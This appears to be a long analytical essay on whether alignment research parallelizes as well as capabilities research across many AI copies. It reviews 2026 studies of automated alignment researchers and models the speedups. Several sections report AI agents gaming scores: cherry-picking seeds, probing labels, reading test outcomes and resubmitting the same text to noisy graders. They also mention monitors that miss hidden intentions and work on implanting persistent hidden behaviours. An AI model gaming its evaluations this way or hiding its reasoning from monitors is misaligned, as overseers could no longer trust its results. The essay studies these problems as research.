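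The tables are similar in their top halves and differ mainly at the bottom, where capabilities researchers wait for machines while alignment researchers wait for ideas and judgement. Copies that think faster would speed up ideas, and perhaps judgement, far more than training runs. This is a reason to doubt that alignment must fall behind in an automated laboratory, if the copies are good at conceptual work and people can tell when they have done it well.

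Work can also move up the table. Researchers could once only argue about whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Then they designed an experiment to test this and a score that measures how much of the stronger model's ability the weaker one brings out. Agents can now work on improving that score in parallel, so a good score is an example of Trammell's parallelization technology. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that if agents start inventing the scores themselves, a flaw in one will spread to all the research aimed at improving that score.

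### No separate measurements of λ

Nobody appears to have measured λ separately for alignment and capabilities research, and existing tests of agent teams don't separate the two fields either. In 2020, someone asked *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* One answer pointed to Yudkowsky's essay, and another to an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano seemed to reject the claim. Neither answer included data.

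Measuring the penalty for alignment would first require a measure of progress. Scores on known failures are available, but they mainly cover the work near the top of the table, so they would probably understate the penalty. In Soares's toy case, for example, anyone who measured only the 900 parallel years would find a λ of 1 for up to 180 people and miss the serial chains that determine when the work is finished.

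Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could be adapted for this purpose. One would give agents the notes and code from a finished research project and compare how well they and people continue it. Another would vary how teams of people and agents collaborate on problems with known answers. If someone also varied the number of agents and used matched projects from both fields, the time each team took to reach the known result would give a first estimate of λ for each field. The comparison would still leave out the final safety judgement on a new model, because there is no known answer to check it against.

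## Experiments with parallel automated alignment researchers

In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which teams of AI copies did alignment research. They are the closest thing so far to a test of how well such work can be split among copies, although both used problems that a computer can score.

### Nine copies on one problem

Wen, Qiu and colleagues' April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, is about weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of using a weaker model to train a stronger one. A small teacher model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and a larger student model has to learn from those labels.

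The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it learns from correct labels instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25. One that reaches 79% has a PGR of 0.95.

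The main task was to judge which of two chat answers is better. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. The copies worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per copy-hour.

Each copy worked in its own isolated computing environment. It could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code through shared storage and send its predictions to a server that returned a PGR. It chose its own ideas and experiments. When the researchers prescribed a fixed workflow during development, the copies did worse, because they had to plan a full experiment before they could quickly check whether the idea made sense.

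The copies made quick progress, but they also put in more time. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the copies' total. We also can't tell from the study what the ninth copy added, because the data fit both λ = 1 and λ = 0.5. The nine copies worked for about 89 hours each, and a single copy would have needed 33 days to match them if λ is 1, or 11 days if λ is 0.5.

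#### Starting in different places

Wen and colleagues gave each copy a different and deliberately vague starting direction. They suggested interpretability tools to one copy, for example, and reweighting the training data to another. A second team of nine got no directions. Its copies soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. This team improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the second team reached almost three times the human score, or a PGR a little under 0.7.

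To track the narrowing, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families and calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix. Entropy is 0 bits when all nine copies work in the same family and 3.2 bits when each has its own. Entropy fell quickly in the team without directions but stayed high in the team with them. This is the same duplication as in the earlier toy model, but in a real alignment project. There was only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference in scores.

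The copies did much worse with more detailed guidance, when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The ideas again leaned towards self-training, and many that sounded principled failed in practice. A copy with only a vague direction could drop a bad idea after the first disappointing result.

The researchers also tried three ways of sharing findings. Two required the copies to search a remote database, which they mostly did by keyword. The third worked better. It put every finding directly into each copy's sandbox, where a copy could come across a result it would not have known to look for. This comparison comes from development notes, and the researchers did not count how often one copy took up another's idea.

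#### Other tasks and a larger model

The best method carried over to two tasks the copies had not worked on. It reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging code, which was still double the human baseline. The second method the researchers tested reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

Wen and colleagues then used Anthropic's own training system, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the student, to test a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect their way of getting the model's judgements was too simple. They also think the copies tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

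#### Gaming the score

The copies found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher.
- On code, copies ran the programs against tests and read off which ones worked.
- Some trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result.
- Some changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label.

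None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but when they patched the environment, the copies found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high because the copies could submit as often as they liked, so the results on new tasks are better evidence. Unlimited submissions would also distort a measurement of λ, because a larger team would make more submissions and have more chances at a lucky score, which would look like a gain from parallel research.

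### Five copies on each of ten failures

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each behaviour. Before they started, four other agents surveyed the literature. Each copy then read the survey and a shared leaderboard, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the copy trained the target model, and a separate program scored the result. Scores and code went to a forum that all five copies could read. The copies repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

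The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes. For each failure, the researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them shows no improvement. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores 0%, while one that closes 40% on all three scores 40%.

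| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed (%) | Size of larger test model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in the measure of success | 96 | 2 times |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82 | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79 | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67 | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60 | 2 times |
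| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57 | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41 | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40 | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39 | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26 | 2 times |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the copies had never seen. The gains persisted on the larger models in the last column. In Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds long conversations with another to provoke bad behaviour, the selected methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.

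Using several benchmarks was important. When a team worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second and −12% on a third, where it made the model slightly worse.

#### What the safety gains cost

A model can look safer by becoming less capable or by refusing more requests. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop in general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. The check was loose enough to miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues first described the methods as "preserving" capability, then changed this to "largely preserving" in a later version of the paper.

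In two runs of a week each, teams of 12 copies tried to fix ten failures at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. In these runs, the researchers also rejected methods that made a model refuse more harmless requests. That rule accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections in the smaller model's run, including every submission that scored above the eventual winner. The copies found methods with much larger safety gains, but those methods made the model less helpful.

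The copies also worked on a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

#### The comparison with people

For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods and had up to eight hours for each. The copies' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the copies' best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%.

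These figures make the difference look larger than it was, because the copies could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people had to submit an idea without seeing any results. Chen and colleagues conclude that copies could find promising methods for people to refine.

Cheating was rarer than in April, or at least easier to exclude. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those 39, a copy reran an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. The monitor read the copies' written reasoning, so it might miss a copy that hid its intentions.

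### What they show about parallel work

The problems the copies worked on suited parallel work because each copy could test an idea without waiting for the others, and the score showed which result to keep. If five copies try 150 methods in two days, each makes about 30 attempts in sequence, and a single copy would need ten days to try all 150. Anthropic suggests that this volume might make up for weaker research taste, since copies can test many ideas cheaply instead of picking a good one at the start. This approach works only where there is a trustworthy score for choosing the best result.

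Even here, steps that must happen in order limit the speedup. Wen and colleagues write that thousands of copies could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But a training run in their study could take almost two hours, so 800 copies could not have done the 800 hours of work in one hour. Chen and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for failures that appear only when an agent works for days. Researchers would need many long runs to observe such failures, and alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities.

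The two studies have conflicting results on starting directions. In August, Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of team on jailbreaks, with seven runs of each. Some teams got no human idea, some got one idea for all five copies, and some got a different idea for each copy. The teams with five ideas started more varied, with 1.9 bits of entropy compared with 1.5 for the teams sharing one idea. That difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all the teams ended near 0.4 bits. The teams without a human idea finished slightly ahead.

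One possible reason is that the copies in August started from detailed proposals, which had also worked badly in April. Another is that they could see a leaderboard and extend the leader's code, which gave them a strong reason to converge. Convergence may also have been sensible. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique. If that technique is the best available, it is not wasteful for five copies to refine it. The studies differ in too many ways to tell these explanations apart.

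It is also unclear how much sharing helps. On sycophancy, the five copies closed 23.3% of the gap within 150 attempts when they could read each other's results, and 17.1% when they could not. But a team that kept the forum and lost internet access closed 29.4%, about six points more than the full set-up. Each set-up was run only once, so differences of six points could be noise.

Neither study allows an estimate of λ, because no two team sizes worked on the same task under the same conditions. The April team always had nine copies. The August teams had five, eight or 12, but the teams of eight worked on one benchmark at a time, and the teams of 12 had far more chips and worked on much larger models.

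The week-long runs show that easy gains can run out quickly. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the team found its best method on the third day, and 112 more submissions over 80 hours brought no improvement. This plateau reflects the difficulty exponent β more than λ, since a single copy would presumably have reached the same plateau later.

### Teams on harder-to-score work

According to Wen and colleagues, the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations, which is harder to hand over to agents. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. In the August study, where the benchmarks already existed, human ideas made no difference.

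The most direct evidence about poorly scored alignment work comes from *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a paper from the research organisation Arcadia Impact. It describes three projects in which four to six Claude agents shared their findings and competed on a leaderboard. In the most open-ended project, the agents had to collect evidence that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers and write a blog post about it. A language model graded each version of the post.

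After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the grades were noisy, and all of them began resubmitting the same text, hoping for a higher grade. A rerun with a different model and a different number of agents had the same result. The best score could keep rising without the research improving, so extra agents added almost nothing of value. The researchers acknowledge that the instruction to argue for a fixed conclusion may have encouraged this.

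Another project went much better, although its score was useless because the agents' first attempts already reached the maximum. The agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that further training would not remove it. They invented harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. So parallel research can succeed with a weak score, though it may fail if agents can raise the score by luck.

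Most interpretability projects with several agents divide the work by role, so they provide little evidence about the effect of adding copies. *Mechanist* (2026), for example, uses separate agents in sequence to propose hypotheses, run experiments, verify results and plan the next round. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that tests competing explanations of individual features inside a model. Such work is easy to divide, but the agents' skill may still be the bigger constraint. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested ten agent set-ups on 20 interpretability tasks and found them well behind an expert baseline. Progress is also hard to grade because, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) points out, the results are open-ended, vary between runs and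 often have no clear correct answer to be compared with.

Auditing, the search for hidden bad behaviour in a model, offers better evidence. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an Anthropic agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. Another Anthropic agent found the flaw in a deliberately misaligned model in 10 to 13% of its investigations. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that success rose to 42% when a separate agent pooled the findings of several investigations. Four or five independent investigations would be enough to reach 42% if the pooling agent always recognised the right answer. If more than five were pooled, some of the effort was duplicated or some correct findings went unrecognised.

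### A test for λ in alignment research

Auditing would also be a good way to measure λ, because researchers know which behaviour they planted but can withhold any score from the agents. *AuditBench* (2026) already provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an investigating agent that can use different tools. The agents would have to decide which leads to follow and when the evidence was strong enough, as they would with a real model.

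A study could give each model to separate teams of 1, 4, 16 and 64 copies. Every hour, the researchers would ask the lead copy for its team's current answer in a branch of its conversation, so the question would not affect the rest of the work. Arcadia Impact already questions its agents this way. Graders who did not know the team's size would later compare the answers with the planted behaviours.

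λ would follow from how long each team size took to be right about half of the models.

The planted behaviours should be new, because agents that know the published list could guess from it. Some models should have no planted behaviour, so that a team can't do well by always reporting a problem.

To estimate λ, testing a wide range of team sizes matters more than timing each one precisely. If the measured time for each size has a standard error of 25%, comparing one copy with two would give λ to within about 0.5, which is too imprecise to be useful. Comparing one copy with 64 would give it to within about 0.09, enough to distinguish 0.4 from 0.7.

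Experimenters also need to decide whether to add chips as they add copies. If each copy gets its own chips, the experiment measures the return to labour and compute together. If all the teams share a fixed number of chips, it measures p, the exponent on labour alone. Running both versions would separate the parallelization penalty from the effect of a chip shortage.

The comparison also needs to be fair to the single copy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found that on one machine-learning task, doubling an agent's session from six hours to 12 raised its average score by only 0.7 points, while two agents working together for six hours gained 5.4 points. Taken literally, this would put λ above 1, but the single agent may have got stuck. Restarting it with a fresh context would reduce this problem. In one of Arcadia Impact's runs,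 a restart returned an agent to real research for a while.

The researchers could also look for the source of the losses by running 64 copies separately on each model and having another copy choose among their answers. If the right answer rarely appears, the copies are duplicating one another's ideas. If it appears often but the copy choosing among the answers misses it, the limit is that copy's judgement, the difficulty that Bowkis and colleagues expect in safety assessments. Comparing these results with those of the 64-copy teams would show whether communication helps.

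A matched capabilities task could use the same agents and team sizes. For instance, researchers could plant a subtle flaw in a training program and ask each team to explain why the resulting model is weaker than it should be, again without a score. The two tasks would need to be about equally hard for a single copy. Running all four team sizes for 24 hours on 20 audited models would take about 41,000 copy-hours. This would cost roughly $160,000 at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid to run each copy, not including chips for experiments. Three quarters of that would go to the teams of 64.

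## What the penalties imply for speedups in safety and capabilities

Without separate measurements of λ, we have to assume values to compare the two fields. Suppose λ is 0.4 in safety research and 0.6 in capabilities research, and a company gives each field 1,000 times as much labour. If only labour matters, safety research goes 1,000^0.4 ≈ 16 times as fast and capabilities research goes 1,000^0.6 ≈ 63 times as fast, so the speedup in capabilities is about four times as large.

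Compute can reverse that order. With a fixed supply of chips, the exponent on labour is λα, where α is the labour share. Forethought's value for capabilities research is α = 0.5. Many alignment experiments need few chips, so suppose α is 0.9 in safety research, a value chosen only for illustration. The gains from 1,000 times the labour are then

- safety: 1,000^(0.4 × 0.9) = 1,000^0.36, or 12
- capabilities: 1,000^(0.6 × 0.5) = 1,000^0.30, or 7.9

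Safety research now gains more, even though its parallelization penalty is larger, because capabilities researchers lose so much to the shortage of chips. The two fields gain equally from the same multiple of labour when

λ × α in safety = λ × α in capabilities

With the other values unchanged, safety research speeds up more than capabilities research if its labour share is above 0.75. If its labour share is 0.9, this is true for any λ above 0.33.

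New chips help capabilities research more than safety research. If the company also gives each field ten times the compute for experiments, and λ applies to labour and compute together, the gains become 13 for safety and 16 for capabilities. About five times the compute makes the gains equal.

The break-even condition also assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing chips at a steady rate (σ = 1). The table relaxes that assumption using Whitfill and Wu's formula, with the same λ and α, 1,000 times the labour and no new chips.

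| How easily labour replaces compute | Safety gain | Capabilities gain |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| σ = 1 | 12 | 7.9 |
| σ = 2.58 | 15 | 32 |
| Only labour matters | 16 | 63 |

Capabilities research speeds up more than safety research once σ is above about 1.2. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ for AI companies were 2.58 and roughly zero, so their data don't show which field would gain more, even if everyone agreed on λ.

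### Dividing a million copies

A company doesn't have to expand both fields by the same factor. Suppose it has 950 capabilities researchers and 50 safety researchers, and adds a million AI copies, each as good and as fast as one of these researchers. The table shows the gains from different ways of splitting the copies between the two fields, if only labour matters.

| Copies added to safety | Copies added to capabilities | Safety gain | Capabilities gain |
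|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (the old proportion) | 950,000 | 16 | 63 |
| 200,000 | 800,000 | 28 | 57 |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 40 | 43 |
| 986,000 | 14,000 | 52 | 5.2 |

Raising safety's share from 5% to 50% makes safety research 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise have been and slows capabilities research by about a third. Raising it only to 20% speeds up safety research by 74% and slows capabilities research by 10%.

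Safety gains so much because it starts small. If the rate of progress scales as N^λ, adding one researcher to a field of N raises it by a fraction of about λ/N. The first copy therefore adds 0.8% to the output of 50 safety researchers and 0.06% to the output of 950 capabilities researchers. Safety's smaller size outweighs its lower λ until the safety team is two-thirds the size of the capabilities team.

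If each field keeps its existing chips and the labour exponents are 0.36 and 0.30, an even split gives gains of 28 for safety and 6.6 for capabilities.

These figures probably overstate the speedup for safety, the smaller field. An even split multiplies the safety staff by 10,000, far more than any expansion economists have studied, and λ may well fall as the staff grows. If safety's λ dropped from 0.4 to 0.2 after the first thousandfold increase, the even split would speed up safety research 25 times instead of 40.

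A large speedup may also produce little progress if the starting rate is low. Suppose the original 50 safety researchers would need 100 years to learn how to make a certain kind of powerful AI safe, and the 950 capabilities researchers would need ten years to build it. If the company splits the copies evenly and these speeds last, it can build the AI in under three months but needs two and a half years to make it safe. To finish both at the same time, it would have to give safety 98.6% of the copies, as in the last row of the table, and both would take about 23 months.

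The alternative is to build the AI and wait, which would let the company move its capabilities copies to safety as soon as they finished. But doubling the safety copies this way, from 500,000 to a million, would raise the speed of safety work by only a third.

### What it costs to divert copies

In an automated laboratory, capabilities progress also supplies more copies, so assigning copies to safety slows the growth of the whole workforce. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate the size of this effect using a version of Jones's law in which the number of copies grows in proportion to software quality and compute never runs short. If λ is greater than β, software becomes infinitely good in a finite time, as it can in Forethought's equations. Li and colleagues call that moment the explosion, which is best read as the point by which progress has become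 extremely fast.

If the company diverts a constant share θ of its copies from capabilities research, the time until the explosion grows by a factor of

(1 − θ)^(−λ)

At λ = 0.6, diverting half of the copies delays the explosion but does not prevent it. The wait is 1.5 times as long because the diversion slows progress by the same factor at every level of software.

Li and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, values from an earlier working paper. With those values, the explosion comes after about 17 months, and diverting half of the copies to safety work delays it to about 44 months. Lowering λ to 0.6 without changing β would remove the explosion. If β falls in proportion, to 0.43, the explosion comes after 39 months without diversion and 59 months with it. So with a larger parallelization penalty, a company that worries about speed loses less time by moving copies to safety work, because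 those copies would have added less to capabilities.

Diverting copies from capabilities research delays it even less if that research keeps all of its chips. In that case, if α is 0.5, diverting half of the copies makes the wait only 1.23 times as long.

#### A share that keeps growing

The result changes if the company diverts a larger share as its AI improves. Li and colleagues suppose that the share left for capabilities falls as a power of software quality, A^(−γ). Progress still explodes if γ is below 1 − 1/r, where r is the returns to research effort. At that value software grows exponentially, and above it software grows more slowly than that.

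With their r of 1.39, the threshold γ is 0.28. The company would have to divert 47% of its copies by the time software is ten times better, and 85% by the time it is 1,000 times better. The number of copies working on capabilities still rises 146-fold over that thousandfold improvement, just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With Forethought's lower r of 1.2, the required shares are 32% and 68%.

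The threshold depends on r and not on λ alone, so a mistaken value of λ does little harm here if r is right.

#### Whether safety keeps up

Safety research may not keep pace even if capabilities research slows. Li and colleagues add a second equation for oversight (alignment, control and monitoring). Oversight has its own λ and β, and its labour comes from the diverted copies, so better AI speeds it up too.

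As the explosion approaches, oversight keeps pace with capabilities only if λ − β is at least as large for oversight as for capabilities. A constant share θ affects how far apart the two fields are on any given date, but it doesn't affect which one eventually pulls ahead unless λ − β is the same for both.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.43 in capabilities research, and λ is 0.4 in oversight research. Then oversight keeps up only if its β is 0.23 or less, so ideas in oversight would have to get harder to find about half as fast as in capabilities. Adding compute helps oversight. With labour exponents of 0.36 for capabilities and 0.30 for oversight, and Forethought's β of 0.25 for capabilities, oversight can keep up with a β of up to 0.31.

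The break-even condition λα therefore shows only which field gains more from the initial jump in labour. Over a long period, β matters as much, and it is probably even harder to measure for safety research than λ is.

Li and colleagues give an example in which the diverted share rises towards 100% and there is no explosion, yet oversight falls further behind because its ideas get harder to find so quickly. They also warn that the ratio of oversight to capability may be a poor measure of whether oversight is adequate. A policy can provide valuable time before a dangerous threshold even if it doesn't change the eventual ratio.

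Another of their results is a reason not to rely too much on the infinite end point. In a version of the model where each improvement takes a fixed time to reach the research workforce, no explosion occurs, but growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay, the number of digits in the measure of software quality doubles about every six months.

### Faster and better copies

In all of these calculations, the added copies work at human speed and are no better than human researchers. Faster copies avoid much of the parallelization penalty, and they help most in the field with the higher labour share. In Forethought's scenario of 30 copies per researcher at 30 times human speed, capabilities research goes about 15 times as fast, as calculated earlier. With λ = 0.4 and α = 0.9, safety research goes 30^0.36 × 30^0.9 = 73 times as fast. If the same 900-fold increase in labour came entirely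 from copies at human speed, safety research would go 12 times as fast and capabilities research 7.7 times as fast.

A gain of 73 is too high for any safety research that has to wait for experiments. But it does suggest that a company concerned about safety should use its computing power to run fewer, faster copies for conceptual work, where thinking takes most of the time.

Better judgement also avoids the penalty, and it is the only advantage anyone has measured fairly directly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. In each of eight AI research tasks, a person or model described experiments in words, and a separate coding agent carried them out one at a time on a single H100 chip, using up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt. The coding agent was the same for every participant. At least two of the 24 human experts tried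 each task, and the best of their attempts became the baseline for that task.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as that baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. At that rate, a result that took the expert 40 hours would take about 17.

This gain is in time on the same hardware and isn't equivalent to having 2.3 times as many chips. Jaffe and Sherburn explain that a longer run gives a researcher more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. Better choices therefore shorten the chain of experiments.

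The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. None of the 540 submissions the researchers classified contained an invented component, so the models were getting better at combining and adapting known methods.

Capabilities research may benefit more from this skill than safety research, because its tasks more often have a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts in the comparison could see their scores. But if Opus 5.5 lost the same proportion, its advantage would fall from 2.3 to about 1.1. Multiplying the earlier gains by 2.3 for capabilities and 1.1 for safety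 would raise capabilities from 7.9 to about 18 and safety from 12 to about 13, putting capabilities ahead again.

### Speedups inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to report how much AI speeds up their own research, mostly on capabilities. In a July 2026 note, Kwa used Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per person per day. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI hasn't helped with anything else, each researcher now produces 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as much research. This estimate stays between about 2.6 and 3.1 across a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work.

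The code itself is the weak point, because AI may write more lines to do the same job or write programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate is therefore a little lower, at 2.5, and other people at METR disagree with the modelling.

Research progress depends on compute as well as labour. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt that gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45, so with compute fixed, researchers 2.83 times as productive make research 1.77 times as fast. To double its pace of research, the company would need researchers 3.5 times as productive.

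METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that outsiders don't normally see. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models.

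Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Still, the reported speedup is higher than some forecasters expected. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

#### What a doubling implies about labour

A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding in three steps:

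1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Labour and compute for experiments matter about equally in finding those methods. Labour therefore has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

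Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speedup at about 12 times, close to the last figure. But people judge their own productivity badly. Kwa cites a study in which programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 20% slower. METR (2026) also found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about the risk from automated research, partly because of its small sample and the wording of its questions.

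Cotra stresses that ten times the labour here means researchers who each work ten times as fast, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people. Under a power law, hiring enough people would achieve it, but the number would be large. Matching a tenfold gain in speed takes 46 times as many researchers at λ = 0.6 and 316 times as many at λ = 0.4.

So far, AI has mostly made existing researchers faster, so the observed speedups are better evidence about the labour share α than about λ, the penalty for adding copies. The gap between Kwa's estimate of 2.5 and Cotra's of ten is another reason for caution. Some of the gap may be real, since Anthropic's models improved between the two estimates and Kwa counted only help with code. But both figures depend heavily on assumed exponents.

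#### Whether the speedup feeds itself

Progress can speed up once without continuing to accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in AI capability, measured on Epoch AI's index, made research at least 15% more productive. It roughly estimates the actual figure at 9% since the launch of coding agents, though the figure appears to be rising. That September estimate uses reported gains among engineers, and METR's later finding may justify a higher one.

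Google DeepMind's reports are less clear. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the company's production code but hadn't significantly sped up its AI progress, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

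Both statements could be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a company needs more research labour each year to maintain its pace. AI could supply much of that labour, and so be a major factor in progress, without making progress faster. But the October report is better evidence about speed, because it was based on a capability index and the November remark was a general comment in an interview.

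### Estimates for safety research

Estimates of how much AI speeds up safety research are rougher. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, one safety researcher first expected better tools to make work on toy models three to five times as fast. The research agenda then moved to real models, where jobs took more than three hours, compared with less than an hour for the earlier parameter sweeps, and the results were harder to judge. The researcher lowered the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times.

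This is one person's guess about one project, but it bears on the assumption that labour's share in safety research is 0.9. That value suits research on toy models. As safety researchers move to larger models and longer runs, labour's share probably falls. In the earlier example, capabilities research gains more if that share is below 0.75. Safety research could therefore lose its advantage from cheap experiments as its experiments become more realistic.

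*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares the two fields directly and forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times as fast before safety research does. Its main reasons are that capabilities research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast combines subjective scores for ten research areas, five from each field, and took about a week of thought, so it mostly quantifies the arguments for a larger penalty in safety research.

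The gap may be different for theoretical work. David Demitri Africa tentatively estimates that AI will automate well-defined work in mathematics and theoretical computer science 6 to 12 months later than it automates experimental machine learning. That estimate relies on benchmark scores from before OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the lag may be shorter now, at least for problems whose answers a computer can check.

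Even a short lag before safety research speeds up could matter. If capabilities research runs at ten times its old speed during that lag, it makes five years' worth of progress at the old rate in six months, or ten years' worth in 12 months. A company could avoid this by assigning its first useful research copies to safety, since they would speed up a field of 50 people far more than a field of 950.
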